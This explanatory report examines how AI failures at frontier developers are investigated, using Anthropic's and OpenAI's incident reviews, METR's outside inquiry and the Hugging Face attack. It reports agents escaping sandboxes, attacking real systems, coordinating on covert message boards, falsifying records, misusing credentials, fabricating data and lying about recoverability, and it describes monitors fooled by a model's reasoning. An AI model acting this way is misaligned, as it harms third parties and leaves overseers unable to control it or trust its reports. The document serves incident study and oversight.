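# Post-incident reviews of AI failures at frontier developers

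## What a post-incident review is and what it must explain

A post-incident review is a structured inquiry into what happened in a failure, why it happened and what must change. Aviation, spaceflight, chemical plants and banking all have some form of it, usually with rules on who investigates and how soon. The practice is much newer among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and judged that incident investigation in AI was still immature. People who work on the problem also disagree about who should investigate.

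### The basic terms

*The Importance of Root Cause Analysis During Incident Investigation*, a 2016 fact sheet from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), gives the example of a worker who slips on a puddle of oil on a factory floor and falls. Suppose the worker also breaks a hip.

The worker's fall is an incident. For an AI system, an incident is an event in which the system caused harm or acted outside what its developer or user authorised. If the worker had skidded and caught a railing, the event would have been a near miss, meaning it could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses can make up most of what goes wrong. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

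Organizations and laws define "incident" differently, so two accurate counts of incidents can cover quite different events. US space agencies' terms differ so much that the Air Force Safety Center compiled a glossary, *Rosetta Stone for Space Mishaps* (2024). In the Air Force, an incident is an occurrence too minor to count as a mishap, while at NASA it is any mishap or close call. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split in AI law. A "serious incident" under the EU AI Act requires actual harm, while California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt.

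In OSHA's example of a worker who slips on oil, a manager who looks no further than the oil will mop the floor and tell the worker to be more careful. OSHA would have the manager also ask where the oil came from, how long it had been there and whether anyone had reported it. Those questions lead to the lack of an inspection and repair programme that would have caught the leak. The missing programme is a root cause, a condition whose removal would have prevented the failure or made it much less likely. A failure may have several root causes. A contributing factor, such as poor lighting above the puddle, makes the failure more likely or worse but is not sufficient to cause it.

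How far back an investigation traces causes is partly a convention. NASA (2017), an edition of the agency's mishap rules that has since been replaced, distinguishes the proximate cause, which immediately precedes the accident, from the root cause, which must be an organisational factor such as budget, training or a management decision. Investigators continue until they find such a factor or run out of data. OSHA gives an example of what happens when an investigation stops too early. A plant has several leaks of flammable material that don't ignite, and the employer blames the operators each time. Then a leak ignites and kills several workers. A proper review of the earlier near misses would have found that funding cuts had left the plant with faulty instruments.

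The international federation of airline pilots wants accident reports to list "contributing factors" instead of "causes", as investigators in Australia, Brazil and several other countries already do. It argues in IFALPA's *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) that journalists often read only the paragraph headed "causes", and that this paragraph presents a long chain of circumstances as somebody's fault. The worry about blame is reasonable, but a list of factors that doesn't identify which ones mattered most gives an organisation little help in deciding what to fix first.

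A trigger is the rule for whether a review must take place. A trigger set at an amount of measured harm, such as dollars or deaths, is a loss threshold. For example, a mishap that costs NASA $2 million or more requires a board of at least five voting members, most of them from outside the activity that failed. NASA can also convene a board for a close call that caused no loss, if its officials consider it important enough.

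A supervisor is a body outside the developer with a duty or power to oversee it. For the factory, the supervisor is OSHA. Most accident reports explain only the accident. A cause-and-supervision report must also cover how the supervisor performed, including, for example, whether an inspector had visited the plant and looked at the maintenance records.

### Reporting, investigating and checking the fixes

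Discussions of AI incidents often run together three duties that the factory example keeps apart.

Employers have a duty to report that an incident happened. If a worker breaks a hip and is admitted to hospital as an in-patient, the employer must tell OSHA within 24 hours. The employer must report a death within eight hours, a rule that OSHA (2016) describes as unchanged by its later reforms. Officials then decide which reports deserve an inspection.

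Investigating is a separate duty, which the employer in this example may not have. According to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller's *Accident investigation under OSHA*, federal rules require employers to investigate only under the standard for highly hazardous chemicals, though some states and many insurers ask for more. An ordinary factory can report the broken hip on time, never find out why the oil was there, and still satisfy the federal rules. Under the chemical standard, plants must investigate any event that caused a catastrophic release, as well as near misses that could reasonably have caused one.

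Somebody then has to check that the fixes were made. Even in a chemical plant, this duty is fairly weak. OSHA confirms, in an answer that Paradies (2024) reproduces, that an employer may reject its own team's recommendations if it responds to them and documents what it did. NASA's rules are stricter. The organisation that had the mishap writes a corrective action plan, and a separate safety office monitors the work, reports any failure to carry it out, and verifies completion before anyone closes the file.

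AI law has made the most progress on reporting. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen otherwise, while California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that collecting reports is not enough to learn from incidents. Under the European Commission's template, the initial report needs only a likely cause, and the definitive root cause is left to a final report. This is sensible, but it means the value of reporting depends on a proper investigation in between.

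There is little public sign of such investigations. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, a small online collection of case files, had found no formal investigation, conducted or published, for any of its entries by June 2026. It uses only the public record, so it would miss an inquiry that a company kept private, but an unpublished inquiry is of little use to other developers.

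### How developers train, test and run a model

A reviewer of an AI failure is examining a system that nobody wrote line by line. A model is a very large set of numbers that developers adjust through training. They first train the model to predict text. Later they set it tasks, score the results, often automatically, and adjust the numbers to make whatever led to a high score more likely. This second stage rewards successful outcomes, and the scorer may not check how the model achieved them. If a coding model can pass a test either by repairing the program or by tampering with the test, and the scorer checks only for a pass, training strengthens both habits. Training can therefore produce tampering that no engineer intended or wrote into the code.

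Before release, developers test the model in closed computer environments, often called sandboxes, which have limited or no internet access and contain invented files, accounts and targets. Closed tests are safer and easier to repeat, but they differ from real-world conditions in ways that may matter, and a flaw in a sandbox can let the model reach systems outside it. Sidhu and colleagues start from the assumption that deployment will produce some failures that developers did not anticipate in testing.

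Many of the models now run as agents, which act through software tools over many steps with little human direction. An agent might read a file, run a command, look at the result and pick the next action. A company can start thousands of agents from the same model at once. They all share whatever flaws training left in that model, so the same failure can occur in many of them at the same time. If the agents can communicate, one agent's output also becomes another's input.

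Each run leaves a transcript, which records the agent's reasoning text, messages and tool calls. Few factories keep records this complete, but the agent writes part of the transcript itself, and that part can be false. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. AI Investigations notes that the agent also fabricated records and wrongly stated that nobody could restore the data.

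Investigators need more than the transcript. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that they need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. Sidhu and colleagues would add company records showing which safeguards it had documented, who approved the system, and how staff could raise a concern. Much of this evidence exists only if someone decided beforehand to keep it, and logs of users' conversations raise privacy problems.

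### Where a failure can begin

Consider an agent that deletes a company's live database while tidying up old files. The transcript will show the command that did it. The failure may have begun at any of five points:

- Training. The scorer rewarded finished tasks and never penalised needless deletions, so the model acquired a habit of clearing obstacles out of the way.
- Evaluation. The testers used a sandbox in which every file was disposable, so a dangerous deletion and a harmless one looked alike.
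- The release decision. Testers did see deletions, and managers judged them rare enough to ship the model anyway.
- Deployment settings. The company that installed the agent gave it permission to alter the live database when a copy would have done.
- Use. An employee typed an ambiguous instruction, or an outsider hid instructions in a document that the agent read, a trick known as prompt injection.

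More than one of these can be true of the same deletion, and different organisations hold the evidence for each. The developer has the training records and the minutes of the release decision, while the customer has the permissions and perhaps the only copy of the instruction.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan sort the possible factors differently, into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as prompt injection) and cognitive factors (such as misunderstanding a request). Their scheme is useful for reading a transcript, but a reviewer who stops at "the agent misunderstood the request" has found only an immediate cause. The review must also explain why the misunderstanding was likely and why no safeguard protected the database from it.

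A further difficulty is that the same model can behave differently on the same input. At each step, a model produces a set of probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one fragment at random. Small differences in how the servers carry out the calculation can also change which fragment is chosen when the probabilities are close. In a chat, this may change the wording slightly. For an agent, an early difference can change which file it opens, which changes what it reads next, and after fifty steps two runs from an identical start may have little in common.

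Suppose an agent makes a destructive deletion in one run out of 1,000, and the runs are independent. A developer who tests it 200 times has about an 82% chance of seeing no deletions. Customers who then run it 5,000 times should expect about five. An investigator who later replays the same task 100 times has about a 90% chance of not reproducing the failure, and would need roughly 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A review therefore can't conclude from clean tests or replays alone that the testers were careless or that the customer imagined the problem.

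The same arithmetic affects what "cause" can mean. NASA defines a root cause as something whose removal would have prevented the accident. With a model, a reviewer can often show only that removing some condition lowers the failure rate, perhaps from one in 1,000 to one in 50,000. That is closer to the international aviation definition of a contributing factor, quoted by IFALPA, which requires only a reduced probability. For this reason, the definition of root cause used above includes conditions whose removal makes a failure "much less likely". Wei and Heim conclude that AI safety incidents are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself than security holes, which engineers can patch.

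### Who should investigate

There are four main views:

- The developer should review its own failures, since it has the records, the model and the people who made the decisions.
- Outsiders should investigate by agreement with the developer, as the evaluation group METR did for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face.
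- A public body should have to investigate whenever the loss passes a set amount, as a US inspector general must in a material loss review, the report that follows a bank failure costly enough to the deposit insurance fund.
- A standing public board should investigate AI failures as its permanent job, without regulating anyone, much as the National Transportation Safety Board does for transport accidents in the United States.

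These can be combined, and a developer will presumably investigate its own failures whatever the law requires. The disagreement is over whose account should be authoritative, and it depends on four questions.

A developer could require a review whenever losses exceed a set dollar amount. That rule is hard to dispute after an incident, but it would exclude near misses, such as an agent that escapes its sandbox and does no damage.

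Who should conduct a review depends partly on whether anyone can trace a trained model's behaviour to a cause. If only the developer has the means to try, that favours a review by the developer or by outsiders it gives access to. If nobody can do it reliably, a review might do better to concentrate on the decisions people made about testing, release and permissions, which a public investigator can examine without retraining a model.

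Diffuse harm is hard to review because it is spread in small or uncertain amounts over many people, with no single event to investigate. According to Sidhu and colleagues, how to count such harm as an incident at all is an open problem.

The review must also settle whose supervision to examine. The factory in the example answered to one safety regulator, but a frontier developer reports certain incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and others to national authorities in Europe. Each authority sees only part of what the company does.

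## The case for developers reviewing their own failures

Anthropic and OpenAI publish accounts of their own failures. Such accounts are usually modeled on the blameless postmortem from software engineering, which many companies that run large online services adopted in the 2010s. In a blameless postmortem, the engineers who dealt with an outage write up what happened without blaming anyone.

### The blameless postmortem

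John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, explained the idea in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). Lunney and Lueder described Google's version in a chapter of *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). Suppose an engineer at an online shop changes a setting and the checkout page fails for 40 minutes. The team would typically write its postmortem in four steps:

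1. Timeline. The team uses logs and chat messages to establish when the setting changed, when the first payment failed, when somebody noticed, and what each person did and believed at the time.
2. Impact. They count the failed payments, the customers affected and the money lost.
3. Causes. They ask why the setting broke the checkout, why no test caught it, and why it took so long to notice.
4. Actions. Every fix gets a named owner and a due date. "Be more careful" doesn't count. "Make the tool reject settings that leave payments without a server, by 14 March" does.

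Colleagues from other teams then review the draft, and the company circulates it so others can check their own systems for the same weakness.

The practical reason for withholding blame is to get a full account of what went wrong. An engineer who changed a setting is often the only person who knows what the screen showed and why the change looked safe. If she expects to lose her job over it, she will leave that out. Allspaw argues that punishing people for errors more or less guarantees a repeat, because the company never learns why the error looked reasonable.

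Postmortems that don't name individuals work less well when the failure began with a senior decision. If managers released a model despite worrying test results, the people writing the postmortem work for those managers, and leaving out names may protect the people who need protection least.

### What the developer has that outsiders lack

The developer has the logs and knows the training history, including how saved versions of the model from different stages behaved. Anthropic's largest search of its own records covered roughly 481 million transcripts, which no outsider could have collected.

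A developer can also act quickly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one such review. On 23 July, staff began looking for cases where Claude models had reached the internet from tests that should have been cut off from it. They stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day and found three incidents the next day. They notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July. A public investigator, starting without the developer's records, would probably have spent that week requesting them.

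Finally, the developer can examine things it could not safely publish, such as unreleased models, unfixed security weaknesses and customers' conversations. One of the models in Anthropic's review was an internal research model that the public had never used.

These arguments strongly support having the developer do most of the early work. They give less support for treating its account as final, because an outsider bound by a confidentiality agreement could see much of the same material.

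### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is close to the software-engineering original. From early August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand, and traced the trouble to three faults in the systems that run the models:

- A routing error. From 5 August, some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for very long documents. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to the way the system shared out work made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. The system also tended to send the same person back to the same servers, so some users got poor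 answers repeatedly.
- Corrupted output. On 25 August engineers installed a faulty setting on servers that use one type of chip. It occasionally made very unlikely fragments of text likely, so that Thai or Chinese characters could turn up in an English answer. The fault lasted until 28 August for the Opus models and 2 September for Sonnet 4.
- A compiler bug. Also on 25 August, a change to the way the software picks the next fragment of text exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. The software could then miss the most probable fragment altogether. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in some requests to two other models.

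Anthropic gave no share of requests for the corrupted output or the compiler bug.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer may show little change. The scores were also noisy. The faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints look contradictory, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine change made that day.

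An outsider would probably not have found the compiler bug, and Anthropic's postmortem is admirably specific about it. But it was users who noticed that something was wrong, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on the live service. The published version of the postmortem lists no owners or due dates for these fixes, so readers can't tell whether the company made them on time.

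### Claude models that attacked real systems

In its much larger 2026 review, Anthropic had to divide responsibility between a faulty test and the model taking it. In each incident, a Claude model was doing a security exercise built by an outside contractor, Irregular. The prompt gave the model a fictional target to break into and told it it had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models gained access to the systems of real organisations.

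The first search used an AI agent to look through 141,006 runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. It missed a batch of transcripts, as Anthropic explained in its alignment assessment of September 2026. In August, staff gathering records for an independent inquiry by METR found the batch, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts. An initial filter for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude read those, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

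Using Claude to check Claude is an obvious weakness, though there may be no alternative with this many transcripts. When Anthropic tested one of its Claude-based monitors on the most serious incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The wider search did find that incident again, which is reassuring, but it could have missed others like it.

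Anthropic changed its view of what was at fault between the two accounts. In July, it described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs a test. The prompt had misled the models into taking real systems for part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' own conduct was also at fault. They had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

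Most of the evidence for this change concerns Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies rated 79% of it as likely to come from a real system. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly reached that conclusion for about 1% of its actions.

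The researchers also restarted the run just before the model committed to its plan and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of restarts in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox anyway stayed at about 45%. When they inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model stopped trying to publish the package by its original route.

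Two hopeful points in the July account look weaker as a result. Anthropic was encouraged that its internal research model stopped on its own after recognising that a target was real. But when researchers restarted that run, the model kept attacking in most cases, so the stop may have been luck. The July account also tentatively suggested that more advanced models behave better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Both improved on Mythos 5, but the older Opus 4.7 had a lower rate than either, at 22%. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates because the simulation is designed to draw out bad behaviour.

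In September, Anthropic still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the contractor's systems had been properly sealed. In July it had listed measures that could have revealed the problem sooner, including checking every internet connection beforehand and monitoring the logs live. It attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with the contractor but did not say how that arose, something a postmortem should explain.

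Anthropic also searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning, an analysis an outsider would have struggled to do, and found no single root cause. Milder versions appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training runs early on and 2.0% later, so training did not seem to be rewarding the biased reasoning.

In July Anthropic invoked "a blameless postmortem culture" and promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is fair to the contractor. The usual reason for withholding blame is that engineers speak more freely when they have nothing to fear, but this doesn't apply to a model, whose account may be unreliable whatever anyone promises it. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, and in 27% when the question was described as a private note. The effect is modest, but it is a good reason to test a model's explanations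 by experiment.

Anthropic's review is probably the best example so far of a developer reviewing itself. Before METR had reported, the company published a finding that made its own models look worse. But its first account, which came out when public attention was greatest, got both the number of incidents and the main explanation wrong.

### OpenAI's six incidents and its timetable

OpenAI has focused on publishing incident reports sooner. On 16 September 2026 it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six incidents. It defines misalignment as behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often waited to publish until it could combine several cases.

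Two of the six incidents involved summaries that models write for themselves to continue a long task. An unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 of these summaries, and GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, used its summaries to hide mistakes from the user. Another model used somebody else's access key without permission while looking up earnings figures, then made the figures up when it couldn't find them. A fourth model worked out an answer about the sizes of lakes, uploaded its own file to the internet and cited the file as a source. In the fifth incident, agents used a software repository as a message board, and in the sixth, agents shared files on a public website when the task allowed only local files.

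Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag an incident. Safety and alignment staff then investigate and decide whether to publish. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days when a case is ready to disclose, and within 12 when it needs a minor investigation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Larger investigations have no fixed timetable. OpenAI is also willing to publish before it has fixed the problem, which should help other developers look for the same behaviour in their own models.

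This would be a big improvement on past practice. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates the discovery of the lake incident to 25 May, nearly four months before OpenAI published it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* seems to describe the same incident, which it dates to October 2025. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to find it. The new deadlines can't shorten the time before discovery, because the framework's process starts only when an employee notices something and flags it.

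The deadlines also apply only to the easier cases. OpenAI confirmed that its agents' attack on Hugging Face would have counted as a large investigation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Complicated cases deserve more time, but a developer could at least commit to a date for a preliminary account. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can miss its targets or change them without breaking any rule. OpenAI has said it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

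### Who noticed first

A developer can only review a failure that it knows about, and developers have a mixed record of noticing their failures. The Hugging Face hack was already public when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible, as US senator Blumenthal (2026) pointed out in a letter to the company. OpenAI's staff had missed several warnings in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another Claude incident from its own tests, and Anthropic acknowledged it in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

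| Failure | When it happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in Claude's servers | August and September 2025 | Users, whose complaints led Anthropic to investigate |
| Claude models in contractor-built tests | From January 2026 | Anthropic, in July and August 2026, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Claude Mythos 5 in UK government tests | Reported on 4 August 2026 | UK AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI's six incidents | From October 2025 | OpenAI, with discovery dates from May 2026 |
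| Attack on Hugging Face | July 2026 | The hack was public before OpenAI named its models as responsible |
| Posts on a German-language wiki | From May 2026 | Outside researchers, in late August; OpenAI reportedly knew already |

The most awkward case for self-review is DseWiki, a site for German-speaking programmers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. Then AI agents posted on it thousands of times, sharing ways to cheat on tasks and get around restrictions. Published counts range from 15,000 to 18,000 posts.

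Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned researcher, found the posts while searching the open internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They and two colleagues rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

They had only circumstantial evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link with the company, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI and many other customers use. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* rightly called this suggestive rather than conclusive. On 5 September, the day after the findings came out, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode.

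Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the activity for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. If so, the company failed to disclose the activity as well as to catch it early. The Next Web argues that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has ever caught an agent breakout by automated detection. That is a little harsh, since Anthropic found its incidents with an automated search, though it ran the search months after the events and only because another company's disclosure had prompted it.

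OpenAI replied that it had treated the wiki incident as misalignment, similar to cases it had already shared, and the Hugging Face incident as a security breach. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment Meltdowns* reported that OpenAI also said neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and that it was "past time" to define one. A spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

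The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed a European code of practice with deadlines for reporting serious breaches and harms, but that the wiki fits none of its categories cleanly. The episode still affected a third party, since the site's moderators were deleting the pages and the agents responded by setting up backups. The new framework reserves its slow track particularly for cases involving third parties, so a similar episode today might well have no publication deadline.

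Anthropic has a better answer on detection. The two organisations it managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, and might never have found out without its search of old transcripts. It has since built monitors that block a model's actions while the model is running, and reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew what to look for when it built them.

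Critics want disclosure to be compulsory. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like these, and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits". OpenAI wrote in September that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies can examine for themselves. Outsiders can read the reports published under OpenAI's framework, but OpenAI's staff choose the cases and the evidence.

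## The case for outside investigators admitted by agreement

A developer can let outsiders examine evidence that it would not publish. Both sides agree beforehand on what the outsiders may see and publish, and the outsiders then write their own account. This arrangement needs no new law, but the developer can refuse, and it has most of the bargaining power over the terms.

METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, has done much of this kind of work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of the agents had escaped from sandboxes or tried to hide what they had done.

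### What METR thinks investigators should ask

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR proposed a procedure for such cases. Developers would log every incident and investigate the worst ones in more depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations, or at least review them closely.

The Decoder lists METR's questions. Some concern the scope and character of the conduct:

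- Which models took part, and under what conditions?
- Which safeguards were active?
- How did the agents' reasoning change during the incident?
- Did the agents take active steps to deceive people?
- Did separate copies of a model work together?
- Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances?

The rest concern causes:

- Can investigators trace the behaviour to particular training runs that reinforced it?
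- Did it appear suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned fixes reliably remove the causes?

To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts (or the test environments themselves), interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data for earlier examples of the same conduct. For the most thorough investigations, METR would add ablation tests, in which researchers leave out part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

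METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to give the public the basic facts sooner. That seems right, but only as a first step, because judging whether a fix will work requires knowing what caused the failure. A root-cause review would also have to cover the people who approved a test or missed a warning, and few of METR's questions concern them.

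### The attack on Hugging Face

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, investigated the attack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's offices. Their 2026 paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives a detailed chronology.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data, called the flag. The instructions ruled out any other route. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, because the specified weakness doesn't lead to the flag.

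Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They got out of their test environment by misusing an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They could also use this service to leave messages for one another, and on 8 July one agent started what became their main message board.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers and spreading through its systems. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

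An agent had already gained administrator access to OpenAI's package service on 26 June, and heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on 4 July. The company opened a security investigation, paused some evaluations and switched to a fresh copy of the service on 6 July. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the first agents in the investigators' data began running that evening.

### Two reports on the same day

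OpenAI and the outside investigators published separate reports on 26 August. OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work, but the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims. OpenAI had also described the episode in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. The table compares the investigators' report with what OpenAI had made public by 26 August.

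| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A longer period: the Black Hat talk covered message boards that agents used in training from May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July | Seven agreed questions about the agents' conduct from 26 June to 13 July |
| Evidence | Its own systems, records and staff, plus the outsiders' work | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
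| Findings | Agents had administrator rights over servers running the package service by 19 July, and compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face | About 1,200 agents used the main board and about 700 joined the attack, mostly to learn how ExploitGym scored them |
| Omissions | The agents' posts on the German-language wiki | Causes in training, safeguards, the extent of the security damage, OpenAI's response and events after 13 July |

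The wiki is an example of what investigators can miss when their scope is narrow. The agreement with OpenAI did not let them examine whether the conduct was part of a broader pattern, but they noted in a footnote that several OpenAI researchers had told them the models tended to set up unauthorised message boards.

### How the outside inquiry worked

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the seven questions on 29 July. Six closely resembled questions in METR's proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they collaborated. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, given how many tasks were impossible, but it was also the most likely to produce an answer that made the model look better.

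The agreement left out all of METR's second group of questions, which asked how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it. It also excluded whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how well the safeguards worked, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

The investigators concentrated on 7–13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read dated from then. OpenAI said it started the formal review period on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the package service that day, and ended it on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. Those dates are sensible for an inquiry into the attacks on Hugging Face, but less so for an inquiry into the agents, which went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems.

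OpenAI and the investigators had planned for two days on site, and it became six:

- 29–31 July. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full copy of the board, which arrived late on the final day.
- 5–6 August. They returned to ask how OpenAI had assembled the data, and to test how complete it was. They took a random sample of messages, found 15 about the attack, and could trace only three of them to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.
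- 15–16 August. OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

The investigators discovered only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, its report would have drawn on less than half of the evidence and missed one of its most important findings.

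The investigators couldn't run the main model involved. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may well have been prudent, but it meant nobody in the inquiry could restart a run with different instructions, which is how Anthropic's staff had learned most about their own model's conduct. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset.

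Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), so the investigators relied on AI to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model used for about 5% of the attackers. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free credits to run the company's models, and the investigators estimate they used about $400,000 worth in six days.

Sol made some bad mistakes. It overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one summary, it did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a deliberately innocent-sounding label. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time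 would have avoided most of the errors. But three people could not have read the transcripts in six days, so the alternative to using Sol was a much longer inquiry.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

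### What the investigators found

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

The agents divided up the work to a surprising degree. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. It had others recruit agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and persuade them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but might help everyone else cheat. The investigators think the agents together achieved several things that no single agent of similar ability could have.

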